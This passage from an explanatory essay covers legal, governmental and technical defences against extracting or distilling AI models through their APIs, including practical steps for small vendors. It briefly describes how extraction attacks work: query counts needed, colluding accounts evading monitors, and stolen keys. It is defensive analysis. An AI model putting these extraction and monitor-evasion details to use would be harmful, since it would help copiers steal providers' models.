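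Defences burden researchers in other ways. Stronger identity checks on educational and research accounts make sense if copiers pose as students or academics, but unaffiliated researchers and people in countries with unusual identity documents may find them hard to pass. Visible blocks can also interrupt research. One reader who commented on the essay about Fable was switched to Opus 4.8 while checking possibly faulty mathematics in a machine-learning paper. The reader thought the model's work was still good after the switch and would not have noticed the change without being notified.

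### Contracts, courts and governments

Providers can also take legal action, and the simplest claim is breach of contract. Anthropic's consumer terms, as the Fable essay quotes them, forbid using its services "to develop any products or services that compete with our Services", including by training AI models. The essay calls this clause "absurdly broad", since it could cover almost any AI research.

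A broad clause makes a breach easier to prove, but a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. The account holder may be a merchant using a false name, and a developer that buys transcripts from a data vendor may never have accepted the provider's terms. Even if a US court ruled against a Chinese developer, the provider could have trouble collecting damages from a company whose assets are mostly in China.

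Copyright gives providers less protection. US law protects only works with a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in 2025, so text written entirely by a model has no copyright. Large providers' terms have also generally assigned any rights in an answer to the customer. A provider would have a better claim if someone copied its software or documentation.

Trade-secret law may be more useful for protecting hidden reasoning than for protecting ordinary answers. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act allows reverse engineering but prohibits obtaining a secret through misrepresentation, and it requires the owner to have taken reasonable measures to protect the secret. Ordinary answers are hard to treat as secrets because the provider sells them to any eligible customer. OpenAI describes protected reasoning as an internal record that can reveal information withheld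 from the final answer. Encryption and access limits would help a provider show that it had tried to keep this record secret.

The number of queries can also matter. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a competitor had used a program to collect millions of insurance quotes from a website. A federal appeals court held that, although anyone could look up a single quote, taking enough of them could amount to misappropriating the secret database behind them. A provider could similarly argue that millions of answers reveal something that one answer doesn't. This argument would be less direct, because a database contains the quotes themselves, while a copier has to train a new model on the answers.

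The main US computer-misuse law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits access without authorization. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who are entitled to obtain information don't break this law merely by using that information for a forbidden purpose. The law is therefore a weak basis for action against a customer whose only offence is training a model on a service's answers, but a stronger one against someone who uses a stolen key. It may also cover someone who returns after an explicit ban. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court ruled against a company that kept accessing Facebook after being told to stop. Neither case involved model extraction, so a court could still distinguish them.

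New legislation would need to define the offence. If breaking a developer's terms of use were enough, companies could decide through their contracts what counted as an offence, possibly including ordinary research. CNAS defines adversarial distillation more narrowly, as large-scale extraction through unauthorized access for the benefit of a foreign adversary. That definition would exclude most research, but also an American start-up that copied a rival's model with stolen keys.

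The US government's public measures against distillation in 2026 have mostly been accusations and advice. The White House office behind the April memorandum advises the president and can't impose sanctions or export controls, which the Treasury and Commerce departments handle. The advisory's recommendations don't bind companies either. Such statements can still have practical effects, such as giving a cloud platform a reason to examine a reseller it would otherwise have left alone.

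Sharing information between companies is probably the most immediately useful of these measures. DoNews reports that OpenAI, like Anthropic, shares indicators of attacks with others in the industry. If one provider discovers that 500 accounts use the same infrastructure, another can search its own service for that infrastructure before the copier finishes extracting the model there.

One company's mistake could spread to the others, so a wrongly suspected customer could lose access to several models without knowing which company first made the accusation. Network addresses are especially unreliable indicators because proxy services and universities share them among many users. Companies could reduce the harm by recording the reason for each indicator, setting an expiry date, and requiring the receiving company to find evidence in its own logs before banning anyone.

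### What a smaller vendor can do

A small company that sells a fraud detector, for example, can't run a threat-intelligence team, but many useful steps don't require one. It can start by checking who may use the model. Treblle, which sells API-monitoring tools, found in its 2025 study of over a billion API requests that 47% of APIs processed requests without authentication. The figure covers all kinds of APIs, including some that are public on purpose, and Treblle benefits from making the problem look large. A vendor can easily check its own model by sending a request without a key.

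The next step is to return only what customers need. If they act on a yes-or-no verdict, the vendor can leave out the confidence score, or give it only to customers who ask and identify themselves. This costs almost nothing, and the 2016 experiments showed that it can multiply the number of queries an extraction takes.

A cap on each account's queries and spending also limits the damage from a stolen key. But caps can't protect a very simple model. Copying a digit recognizer from Amazon's service took 650 queries, and a busy shop might send that many to a fraud detector in a morning. The vendor of such a model would do better to assume that it can be copied and update it often, so that old copies no longer match the current version well.

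Some parts of monitoring are easier for a small service. With 500 customers, a detector that wrongly flags 0.3% of accounts produces one or two false alarms each time it runs, which an employee can investigate in an afternoon. A group of 20 colluding accounts would also make up about 4% of the service's customers, and the monitors tested on real conversations stopped working reliably at 2.5% or less. The statistical detector described earlier needs about 1,500 queries to work well, so it would be more useful for a chatbot or a translation service than for a model that someone can copy with fewer queries.

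The person reviewing the alarm can contact the customer. A real company that has suddenly doubled its traffic can usually explain why, and a small vendor may already know whom to call. A small vendor should avoid secretly altering answers, because it has too few customers to risk losing their trust over a mistake and no staff to investigate complaints. It should also measure its false-positive rate before charging anyone for blocked requests.

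Many small vendors build their products on a model from Anthropic, OpenAI or another provider. Like the Android apps described earlier, these products can give a copier access to the provider's model at the vendor's expense, and the provider may then suspend the vendor's account. Vendors can enforce limits on their own servers, protect the provider's key and refuse requests unrelated to the product's purpose. Some providers let a vendor tag each request with an anonymous user identifier. If one user harvests answers, the provider can then report that user to the vendor instead of cutting off every customer of the product.
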